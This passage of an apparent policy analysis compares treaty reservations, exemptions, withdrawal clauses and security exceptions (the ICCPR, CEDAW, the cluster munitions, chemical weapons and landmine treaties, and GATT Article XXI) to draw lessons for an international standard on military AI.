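| The state is a party without its reservation | The European Court of Human Rights, the Human Rights Committee and, as a presumption, the 2011 guide | Both rules bind A |

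The International Law Commission also rejected the idea that other parties can make an invalid reservation valid by accepting it. In a 2010 draft commentary, it reasoned that this would amount to changing the treaty between two parties in a way that defeats its purpose, which the Vienna Convention forbids. At least one member disagreed, and during the debate the Commission considered adding a sentence recording the view that, in prevailing practice, a party may apply the treaty subject to the reservation whether or not others think the reservation valid. This minority view is quite persuasive as a description of what governments do. The Commission's guide is not binding, and few treaties have a court that can enforce it.

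The Commission's presumption seems the best of these rules for an AI standard, because it forces a government to choose. If a monitoring body found that A's reservation defeated the testing rule, A would have a year to accept independent testing or admit that it won't join on those terms, and its partners would then know which it had chosen. The presumption still requires a monitoring body, and nobody has set one up for military AI.

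### The American reservations of 1992

The United States ratified the civil and political rights covenant in June 1992, fifteen years after President Carter had signed it. The Senate attached five reservations:

- It reserved the right to impose the death penalty for crimes that people had committed before they were 18, which Article 6(5) of the covenant forbids. The reservation did not extend to executing pregnant women.
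- It accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 7 only as far as the US Constitution already prohibited such treatment.
- It declined to ban war propaganda and the advocacy of hatred where this would restrict free speech.
- It declined to give offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty that lawmakers introduced after the crime.
- It reserved the right, in exceptional circumstances, to treat juveniles as adults.

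The Senate added several understandings and declarations, including one that the covenant's main articles were not "self-executing", so people could not rely on them directly in American courts. Chung (2016), in *The Judicial Enforceability and Legal Effects of Treaty Reservations, Understandings, and Declarations*, explains that the United States often uses such statements to limit a treaty's domestic effect and confine its provisions to meanings consistent with American practice. This package left the government with little to change.

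In 1993, eleven European states (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain and Sweden) objected to the US reservation on executing juveniles, and most also objected to the one on cruel treatment. The covenant bars states from suspending either rule, even in an emergency. Yet none of the eleven refused treaty relations with the United States. They wanted it to be a party to the covenant so that the committee could question it, and the Americans presumably knew that. The committee also criticized the reservations in 1995.

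The United States has never withdrawn the reservations. Several American states continued to execute people for crimes committed as minors until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) by five votes to four. The ruling rested on the Eighth Amendment, and the majority cited foreign opinion only as confirmation. The objections may have contributed slightly to that opinion, but they did not change the US government's position. A military AI standard could easily produce the same situation, in which the strongest member enters a reservation and its allies object but are unwilling to exclude it.

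### The convention on discrimination against women

The 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women (CEDAW) has attracted some of the broadest reservations in treaty law. Brunei reserved against all provisions that "may be contrary" to its constitution or to the beliefs and principles of Islam. Outsiders cannot tell from this which duties Brunei has accepted, and those duties may change whenever Brunei's law does. Other states reserved against Article 2, the basic duty to end discrimination, or Article 16, on equality in marriage and the family. CEDAW's text repeats the object-and-purpose test but names no one to apply it. A state could make its duties under an AI standard just as unclear by accepting the standard "subject to national security law".

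Boyes, Eldredge and colleagues (2024), in *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime*, counted 597 objections to reservations across the main human rights treaties up to 2014, of which 228 concerned CEDAW. Objectors most often said that the reservation violated the treaty's goal, spirit or purpose (419 times) or that it was vague (369 times). Germany and four small or medium-sized European states (the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Norway) lodged nearly half of all the objections, while the United States lodged two. Most of those five European states have well-staffed human rights departments.

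Some states did narrow or withdraw their sweeping reservations. In 1991 Malawi withdrew a reservation that exempted it from provisions that clashed with deep-rooted traditional customs. Libya replaced a general reservation in 1995 with narrower ones on inheritance and the family. In 1993 the Maldives accepted only the provisions that it did not consider contrary to Islamic law. After a series of European objections, it submitted a new text in 1999 on marriage, family relations and women's eligibility for public office. Germany objected to the new text as well. The Maldives dropped the part on public office in 2010, after changing its constitution to let women become president. Boyes and colleagues also cite Mauritania, which accepted a recommendation to amend or withdraw its reservation at one review and reported at the next that it had done so.

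Governments have also made military reservations to CEDAW, and withdrew some of them after changing their own policies. Germany made one because its constitution barred women from armed service. It withdrew the reservation in 2001, after the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against the ban and Germany had opened its forces to women. Australia had excluded combat duties, opened those roles to women from 2013, and withdrew its reservation in 2018. Unlike with the sweeping reservations, anyone could see exactly what these covered and when the reason for them had gone.

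In *The Three R's of CEDAW Commitment*, Kreutzer and Mitchell (2024) used yearly data on states from 1981 to 2019 and found that states that had ratified CEDAW with reservations were less likely to see women's rights improve. States with worse records tended to reserve against the core articles, while states with better records reserved against procedural or less central ones. That pattern makes cause and effect hard to separate. A government that reserves against equality in marriage probably had no plans to introduce it, and might have done no better if the convention had forbidden the reservation. Kreutzer and Mitchell used models that correct for this selection, but such corrections depend on strong assumptions. The finding about which articles states choose is more secure, and it suggests that reviewers should look at what reservations cover before counting them.

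### Which governments make reservations?

*Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer 2007) compared the reservations, understandings and declarations that parties had attached to six core human rights treaties, and found that liberal democracies had more of them than other countries. This supports the idea that the governments most serious about human rights are also the most careful about what they sign, rather than the idea that reservations come from governments that don't take a treaty seriously. However, the count includes understandings and declarations, some of which change nothing.

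Hill (2016), in *Avoiding Obligation*, compared the treaty's requirements with how well each country's own law protected civil, political and personal integrity rights. Governments were more likely to enter reservations where domestic law was laxer than the treaty and where their courts were likely to enforce treaty obligations. A democratic government with weak laws and independent judges therefore has reason to enter reservations, while a dictator with obedient judges can ratify without them and change nothing. This account fits Neumayer's result without assuming that democracies have purer motives.

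Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) coded ten core human rights treaties paragraph by paragraph and found support for their theory that states reserve most against "demanding" provisions, meaning strong and precise obligations that require action at home. McKibben and Western, in *‘Reserved Ratification’* (2020), used event history analysis, which models whether and when something happens. They argue that leaders ratify treaties that conflict with their policies because they can use reservations to prevent challenges from parliaments and courts. The type of reservation depends on the leader's policies and relations with those other branches.

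If demanding obligations attract reservations, an AI standard with no reservations might be very popular, or it might be too vague to worry anyone. The studies also suggest that, in a stricter standard, a precise duty to let independent testers into a defence ministry would attract far more reservations than a promise of "appropriate" testing.

### Do objections lead governments to withdraw?

Boyes and colleagues conducted the broadest study of reservation withdrawals. They paired each state that had ratified one of nine human rights treaties with every provision that imposed an obligation. Of the 48,415 pairs, 629, or 1.3 percent, had a reservation. The first stage of their model estimated which states would make a reservation, and the second estimated which of those reservations the states had withdrawn by 2014, taking account of democracy, national human rights institutions and the importance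 of the provision.

In Boyes and colleagues' main estimate, each objection after the first is associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance that a state withdraws its reservation, and the increase levels off after a handful of objections. A review by the treaty's expert committee in the same year is associated with a rise of about twelve points. They conclude that pressure from other states and from committees leads governments to withdraw reservations. For several reasons, their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

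The result for objections is fragile. The article reports that it holds up under a range of further checks, but the tables in the study's *Supplemental Information* are less consistent. When the calculation allows for similarities among reservations to the same treaty, the effect of objections is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the two-stage model or in a simpler linear model. It remains distinguishable from zero in another common type of model. This kind of correction is unreliable with only nine treaties, so it does not refute the finding.

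The result for committee reviews may partly reflect how the study measured them. According to the article, the variable equals one if a state is under review "in the year it withdraws a reservation" and zero otherwise. A reservation still in place would then always score zero, however many reviews the state has undergone. If the data follow this description, the measure is partly defined by withdrawal and would predict it even if reviews had no effect. The supplement's linear models are consistent with this problem, since they associate a review with a rise of about 92 percentage points in the probability of withdrawal.

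The study also leaves out reservations to a treaty as a whole, such as Brunei's, because its method works only for reservations to specific provisions. So it doesn't show whether objections work against the reservations that do the most damage. It also doesn't cover private diplomacy, trade talks or changes in domestic law, any of which could explain why a government withdraws a reservation.

Pakistan's case shows why it is hard to tell whether objections work. It ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 2010 with reservations so wide that many states objected. Across all the treaties Boyes and colleagues studied, Pakistan received 70 objections, more than any other country. Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists publicly urged it to withdraw its reservations in June 2011, and it withdrew most of them later that year. Boyes and colleagues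 attribute this to pressure, and they are probably right. But Pakistan was also seeking trade preferences from the EU, which ties them to human rights treaties, and many of the objectors were EU members. The United States had no comparable reason to care what the same governments thought of its reservations in 1993.

Objections can therefore help, most plausibly against a government that needs something from the objectors, but no study has shown that objections on their own cause governments to withdraw reservations. Their record in human rights may also overstate how well they would work for AI. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos, 2012) found in a random sample of international agreements that human rights agreements were more likely to have reservations than agreements in other fields. Governments have far less practice objecting in security matters, where the reserving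 state may be the ally that protects them.

The 1965 convention against racial discrimination gives objections collective legal force by treating a reservation as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object to it. By 2014 the convention had more than 170 parties, so a successful challenge needed well over 100 objections. In the period that Boyes and colleagues studied, its parties lodged 39 objections to all reservations combined. The threshold might work in an agreement among ten states, but in a large one it protects almost any reservation, because every government that stays silent counts in favour of the reservation.

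## What happens when a treaty forbids reservations?

Drafters can avoid most disputes over reservations by forbidding them. Article 34 of the Council of Europe's AI convention does this, with one exception. The treaties banning chemical weapons (1993), anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) all bar reservations to their articles. Governments still wanted special terms, and many got them in other ways. They negotiated an exemption into the cluster munitions treaty itself, and the US Congress wrote exemptions from the chemical weapons treaty into American law. The landmine treaty left little room for either, and in 2025 five European states gave notice that they were leaving it.

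### Cluster munitions: an exemption in the text

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many small explosives, some of which don't explode at first and kill civilians later. Article 1 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer these weapons, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. Article 19 forbids reservations to the convention.

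The ban on assistance was awkward for governments whose forces fight alongside the United States, which has never joined the treaty. *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that several negotiating states feared the ban would restrict their military cooperation with countries outside the treaty. The United States shared this concern, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011), a research project run by campaigners, cites leaked State Department cables that show how much it did to influence this part of the talks.

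The result was Article 21. Its third paragraph allows parties, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Under the fourth paragraph, a party still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. The first two paragraphs require parties to encourage other states to join and to discourage them from using the weapons. Finabel (2023), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, considers the exemption necessary for NATO, which includes both parties and non-parties to the treaty.

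Governments disagree about how far the exemption goes. Some say it lets a party's forces take part in a joint operation but not help with any banned act. Others say the ban on assistance doesn't apply during joint operations, so only the minimum restrictions in the fourth paragraph remain.

| What a party's officer does in a joint operation | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plans an offensive with an ally that owns cluster munitions | Allowed | Allowed |
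| Refuels an ally's aircraft, knowing that it is about to drop them | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Asks for a cluster strike when the ally has the final say on the weapon | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Asks for one when the choice is exclusively the officer's own side's | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fires one | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Human Rights Watch (2010) defends the narrow reading, arguing in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* that the third paragraph merely clarifies that taking part in a joint operation does not in itself violate the treaty. The ICRC likewise wants governments to read Article 21 as a whole, including the duty to discourage use. It would be strange for a treaty to require an officer to discourage a cluster strike but let the officer help with it.

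The wording favours the broad reading more than these critics admit. "Notwithstanding" normally means that what follows prevails over the provision named, and the ban on certain requests would be unnecessary if Article 1 still prohibited every form of encouragement. Still, the narrow reading fits the treaty's purpose better and has more support. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that a majority of parties and signatories appeared to accept its strict interpretation of the disputed points, while a small number took the opposite view. Those few include some of the closest American allies, for whom the question matters most.

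### Three national laws and a depot in Germany

Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have written versions of the broad reading into their criminal law. Britain's 2010 act gives people a defence against a charge of assisting with cluster munitions if they acted in the course of an international military operation. Australia's 2012 act has a similar defence and also lets visiting forces from states outside the treaty keep and move the weapons on Australian territory.

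Canada's 2014 act is the most detailed. Canadian personnel may direct or authorise a joint operation in which an ally might use cluster munitions, and may ask for their use if the choice is not exclusively Canada's. The original bill would also have let Canadians on exchange with allied forces use the weapons themselves, but Parliament removed that permission. In a hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian MP asked whether any other country's law lets senior officers authorise or order such use by allies.

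If Canada had made a reservation on these terms, its partners would have had twelve months to object. An act of parliament triggers no such period, and the convention has no court to decide whether the act goes too far. The soldiers who rely on the act are left with that uncertainty. In a British parliamentary exchange in June 2025, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*, a member asked whether the government was certain that the narrow reading was wrong and so could not support a successful legal challenge.

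A further dispute arose after 7 July 2023, when the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. German broadcasters reported in 2024 that some had come from an American depot at Miesau in western Germany. Germany is a party to the convention, while the United States and Ukraine are not. The convention bans "transfer", but its definition requires a change of ownership and control as well as physical movement, so Germany did not transfer anything. It is less clear whether Germany gave forbidden assistance by letting the weapons cross its territory. Human Rights Watch (2011) had already listed transit and foreign stockpiles among four unresolved questions about assistance.

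Germany could also invoke Article 21, since hosting American forces is military cooperation. But the drafters were mainly concerned with soldiers who fight beside an ally, and this argument would extend the exemption to a supply route for a war in which neither Germany nor the United States was fighting.

The exemption has affected diplomacy too. Before the convention's 2021 review conference, a few parties opposed a sentence condemning all use of cluster munitions, arguing that it was incompatible with their right to join operations with states outside the treaty (Human Rights Watch, 2021). That argument is weak, because a government can fight alongside an ally and still condemn one of the ally's weapons. But it shows that an exemption for conduct can also affect what governments are willing to say about the rule.

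### Chemical weapons: inspections with limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars reservations to its articles and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with its object and purpose. Its most intrusive tool is the challenge inspection, by which one party can have international inspectors sent to any site in another. The inspected state has no right to refuse. In *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Masahiko Asada describes the procedure:

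1. The requesting state applies to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections. Only a three-quarters vote of all 41 members of its Executive Council can stop the inspection, so members who abstain or stay away in effect support it.
2. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter, which gives it about five days in total.
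3. While they wait, inspectors may monitor the exits and take air, soil and other samples in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter.
4. Inside, the two sides negotiate "managed access". The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many buildings the inspectors may choose to enter. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation.

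Managed access lets a state protect a secret without closing the site. For example, if a factory makes secret aircraft coatings next to a suspicious reactor, the owner can cover the coatings line while inspectors test the reactor. Trial inspections have shown that states can protect commercial and military secrets this way. But in the convention's first eight years no state requested a real challenge inspection, and there is no public record of one since. Managed access has therefore mattered mainly in drafting the convention, when it allowed governments to accept inspections "anywhere" without a general right of refusal.

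The inspection rules for chemical weapons would need changes for AI. A five-day delay before inspection is tolerable for chemical weapons because production leaves traces that are very hard to clean up, but an armed force could replace the software in a targeting system in minutes. Inspectors of such systems would need records from before they arrived, such as tamper-proof logs of which version was running. With those records, a defence ministry could hide the target list and still let inspectors test the stop function.

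### The American exemptions

The US Congress did not consider managed access sufficient. Section 307 of its *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets the president refuse any inspection on determining that it "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Section 304 forbids sending samples from an inspection to a laboratory abroad. Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) describes a third exemption, which sharply limited how many American chemical plants had to make declarations and accept routine inspections.

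Section 307 does everything that a reservation to the inspection article would have done, but other parties had no formal way to object to it. It has no time limit, and the president alone judges whether there is a threat. Congress required a yearly report on inspections, which must cover disruptions to inspections in other countries but need not cover the president's own refusals.

There is no public record of a president using this power. If one did, Asada concludes, the United States would be in breach of the convention, because a state's own law does not excuse it from a treaty. The rule on samples has a more immediate effect, since the OPCW can normally send samples to designated laboratories elsewhere. At first, though, inspectors seldom needed that option. A 2003 OPCW background paper reports that they had used the organisation's own approved analytical equipment in only one chemical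 industry inspection.

### Did other states copy them?

Critics expected from the start that other countries would copy the American exemptions. Before the 1998 act passed, Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* warned that the proposed power to refuse inspections contradicted the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* recorded fears among the treaty's supporters that this power would give other nations an excuse to do the same. In 2001 Tucker wrote that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the American provisions.

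India's law supports him. Section 4 of the Parliament of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), passed 22 months after the American act, lets the government deny an inspection it considers contrary to India's national security or economic interests. The economic ground goes beyond the American text. But the section covers only chemical weapons production facilities, while the American power covers any facility. If the section is read literally, India could not use it to keep inspectors out of a suspicious fertiliser plant without conceding that the plant was a weapons facility.

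The Indian act does not mention the American one, but the timing, the resemblance and Tucker's account are fairly strong circumstantial evidence that India copied it. For Russia, the only evidence is Tucker's remark, which describes first steps and not a finished law.

Tucker's account also gives a clearer example of harm to the other parties, though the cause was lateness rather than an exemption. The United States submitted its declaration of chemical plants three years late, partly because Congress was slow to pass the implementing law. Inspectors could not visit American plants in the meantime, so European companies received most of the inspections. In 1999 the European states refused to accept any more inspections until the United States complied. Iran, which was also late with its declaration, used the American delay as an excuse.

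The president's power to refuse inspections also made it harder for the United States to use the treaty against others. Washington accused Iran of violations at the 2003 review conference, and Iran responded by criticising American conduct, including the implementing law. If the United States had requested a challenge inspection in Iran, Iran could have demanded one in return, and an American president who refused it would have broken the treaty. As a remedy, Tucker proposed that the president pledge not to use the power.

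The exemptions weakened the means of catching hidden violations, which is a serious loss, but states continued to carry out the treaty's main duty under international supervision. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, the last declared stockpile in the world, on 7 July 2023, the same day it announced the cluster munitions for Ukraine.

### Landmines: leaving the treaty

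The landmine treaty has fewer members because its drafters refused to make exceptions. In 1997 the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines help to defend the border with North Korea. The other negotiators refused, and the United States never joined. Article 19 of the treaty forbids reservations. Article 20 lets a party leave on six months' notice if it gives its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. But a party that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. The cluster munitions convention has the same withdrawal rule.

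Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. On 18 March 2025, twelve days after that withdrawal took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also intended to leave.

| State | Treaty | Gave formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
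| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, which has never joined the landmine treaty and has laid mines across Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that a likely attacker would use against them. Other parties expressed regret but could not stop them.

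The wartime rule may have encouraged them to leave early. Drafters included it so that a government could not abandon the treaty when mines became most tempting. But a government that fears invasion knows it must leave while still at peace or not at all. A similar rule in an AI treaty might lead nervous states to withdraw during a crisis that would otherwise have passed.

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on Ukraine's withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 29 June 2025, but under Article 20 the withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended. In July Ukraine therefore notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Several parties objected that the treaty has no provision for suspension, and the dispute was still open when the parties held their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025.

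Ukraine's best argument comes from Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving or suspending a treaty, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The scale of Russia's invasion may have been unforeseeable when Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005, but the drafters foresaw that a party might be at war, because they wrote a rule for it. The objecting states therefore have the stronger legal case. Their position is still uncomfortable, because it holds the one party fighting a full-scale invasion to a rule that its safer neighbours have avoided.

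### How much notice should a state give?

Finke applies this experience to a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI models. Most of the earlier treaties in the comparison let a state leave, but on different terms.

| Agreement | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No reasons needed, but no exit before the end of 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | "Extraordinary events" that jeopardise the state's supreme interests |
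| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The same |
| Landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) | Six months | A full explanation, and no exit during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year | No reasons needed, but no notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | Extraordinary events, and no exit during an armed conflict |
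| Finke's AI proposal | Four months | Extraordinary events |

Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously well behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The notice period should give members time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier data centre in about four. A member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the cap by the time a rival building that fast was ready to train, whereas the landmine treaty's six-month notice period would bind it for two months longer.

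The calculation depends on when the member finds out. If its intelligence service discovers the site after two months, four months' notice is also two months too long. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent a rival's build-up. With good monitoring they could predict one, and the treaty could require longer notice. If construction were faster, the notice period would need to be shorter.

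Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. Short notice favors the state that wants to leave, because the others have less time to change its mind or prepare for its departure. But even a few months can give a state time to reconsider. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed its decision before the period ended, although it announced its withdrawal again in 2003.

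Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because an outsider might catch up. If every state capable of frontier AI had joined, Finke would recommend having no such clause, partly because governments have used them controversially. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. Many states still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Requiring a government to name the "extraordinary events" behind its withdrawal therefore produces a public explanation, but it has not stopped determined governments from leaving.

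The four months also do not apply to rules on how armed forces use AI. A state that wanted to drop the testing rule for targeting systems would not need a new data centre and could field an untested system almost at once. The more relevant period is the time its allies would need to revise joint plans that relied on tested systems.

### Exit compared with exemption

Withdrawal is much more visible than the use of an exemption. A government that leaves the landmine treaty has to explain itself to the Security Council, and all five departing states put the decision to their parliaments. The American power to refuse inspections is also public, but only as one sentence in a long statute, and journalists had to uncover the shipments from Miesau. Partners can plan for a withdrawal because they know when it takes effect, but they may not learn how a government interprets an exemption until it has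 used it.

Withdrawal is also easy to reverse on paper. The United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined soon afterwards and then gave notice of withdrawal again. Congress could repeal section 307 just as easily, but it remains in the U.S. Code because an unused exemption creates little pressure for repeal. The physical effects of withdrawal can last much longer. Lithuania could rejoin the landmine treaty in a year, but any mines it had laid by then would take far longer to clear.

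It is less clear whether other states copy withdrawals or exemptions more. Finke reports that North Korea is the only state to have used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause, and that no state has left the biological weapons or nuclear prohibition treaties. Withdrawals are therefore rare, but five states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty within eight weeks of one another. They openly coordinated some of this and all feared Russia, so it is hard to tell whether they were imitating each other or responding to the same threat. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. India probably copied the American chemical weapons exemptions, and Russia may have done so too.

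Whether the other parties do better to accept an exemption or lose members depends on what the exemption would cover. An exception for border defence might have kept the five states in the landmine treaty and bound by its duties to clear old minefields and help victims. But border defence is one of the main military uses of mines, and any party could have claimed the same exception. Without it, the treaty has lost five members but remains a complete ban for more than 160 others. The cluster munitions exemption was more worthwhile, because Britain, Canada and Australia gave up their own right to use the weapons in return for permission to fight beside an ally that had not. It would have been better still if the drafters had specified which kinds of help to that ally they meant to allow.

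## Who decides whether a security exception is justified?

Congress let the president alone judge whether a chemical weapons inspection threatens national security. Many treaties contain a similar exception, and a few words can determine whether anyone else may check a government's judgement. If an exception is reviewable rather than self-judging, a court, panel or committee can examine whether the government met its conditions. Governments have argued over this difference mainly in trade law, while human rights law has the most detailed rules for emergencies.

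### The wording of Article XXI

Article XXI of GATT, the trade agreement that is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), contains both kinds of wording. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the article along with the main rulings on it. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only if the action

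- relates to nuclear materials,
- relates to trade in arms or to supplying a military establishment, or
- is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Lawyers disagree about how much of the exception the words "which it considers" apply to. On the narrowest reading, a government decides only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also defines its essential security interests. On the widest, it also decides whether there is an emergency, which leaves a panel nothing to review.

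### Russia's transit restrictions

No WTO panel had interpreted Article XXI before *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). In 2016 Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the Ukrainian-Russian border directly. Lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross Russia at all. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that the panel lost jurisdiction once a state invoked the article, and did not try to show that the restrictions complied with trade rules. The United States, a third party in the case, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said no legal criteria existed for judging a state's view of its own security.

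The three panellists rejected the widest reading. They reasoned that the list in paragraph (b) is meant to limit a government's discretion, and that it would limit nothing if the same government decided whether its action fitted the list. The drafting history supported them. In 1947 the American delegate had warned that an exception for anything relating to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun".

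| Question | Who decides | How closely a panel looks |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Fully, as a matter of fact |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Fully |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | The state must describe them in good faith, clearly enough to show that they are genuine |
| Does the action protect those interests? | The panel | Only to rule out an implausible link |
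| Was the action necessary? | The state | Not at all |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't qualify. A government needs to explain little in the middle of a war, but much more when its claimed emergency is far removed from one.

Russia said very little. Its lawyers put a "hypothetical" case to the panel involving unrest in a neighbouring country, a border out of control, refugees and sanctions. They did this to avoid introducing information that Russia could not disclose. They then pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel called this explanation "minimally satisfactory". It found that public evidence, including UN General Assembly resolutions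 and other countries' sanctions, proved the emergency, and Russia won. Neither government appealed, and both praised the ruling.

The case shows that a panel can review a security claim without seeing any secrets, but also that a state at war can easily pass the test. The panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency, so a government could start a conflict and then use it to justify an exception. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the dispute, found obvious commercial motives for the restrictions, which cast doubt on whether Russia had acted in good faith.

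In 2020, a later panel did reject part of Saudi Arabia's claim to a security exception. It accepted that the country's break in relations with Qatar in 2017 was an emergency, and that rules keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could serve Saudi security. But it saw no plausible connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was copying the broadcaster's programmes.

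### Steel, aluminium and the American refusal

In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium under Section 232, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey pursued their complaints until WTO panels ruled. The United States maintained that it alone could judge its security, but *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) notes that it also argued, in its closing statements, that an emergency existed. According to *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), the claimed emergency was mainly global excess steelmaking capacity. The panel in China's case (WTO, 2022) did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency, so Article XXI did not justify the duties.

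The American government rejected the rulings on the day they appeared, 9 December 2022. Its trade spokesperson, Adam Hodge, said that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's response to security threats and that the duties would stay (USTR, 2022). In January 2023 the United States announced an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments, so the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely (Wiley Rein, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, 2023).

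Panels also ruled against countries that had retaliated with their own duties. China lost in August 2023, as CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recounts, and Turkey lost that December. The Turkish ruling is compatible with one from 2022, although Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) describes them as conflicting because the later panel treated the American duties as security measures. That panel was deciding whether the duties were security measures or "safeguards" (temporary protection against a surge of imports), and a duty can be a security measure without meeting Article XXI's conditions. Overall, America's partners won rulings they could not enforce and lost the cases about their own retaliation.

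The United States has since tried to have the exception declared self-judging. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed an official interpretation to that effect. Affected members could still have brought a "non-violation" claim, which seeks compensation for a lost trade benefit without alleging that anyone broke a rule. The Trump administration's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) goes further and would limit adjudicators to noting that a member had invoked the exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the offer of compensation still stands.

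An official interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the members, and they have not adopted one. The American ambassador, Joseph Barloon, said in May that the ministerial conference in Yaoundé had failed to deliver key outcomes and dismissed the draft reform programme as flawed (Barloon, 2026, in *WTO General Council Meeting*). A General Council meeting in October also ended without decisions on reform (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). On 24 November, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

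The best American argument is that litigation over security is "futile", because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential after losing a case. The steel dispute supports this, although the United States contributed to that outcome by keeping the appeals body closed. A ruling without enforcement still has some value, because other governments now know that excess steel capacity does not count as an emergency, and a state that wants to use the same excuse has to argue against a published decision. Under the American proposal, other governments would learn only that a member had invoked the exception.

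### Suspending rights in an emergency

The derogation clauses in human rights treaties leave governments much less freedom than Article XXI does. The main models are Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, which the state must officially proclaim | War or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation |
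| Necessity | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same |
| Notice | To the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, with the provisions suspended and the reasons | To the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, with the measures and the reasons |
| End | No fixed limit, but the state must give notice when it ends the derogation | The same |
| Rights that no state may suspend | Include life and freedom from torture and slavery | Include freedom from torture and slavery, and life except for deaths from lawful acts of war |

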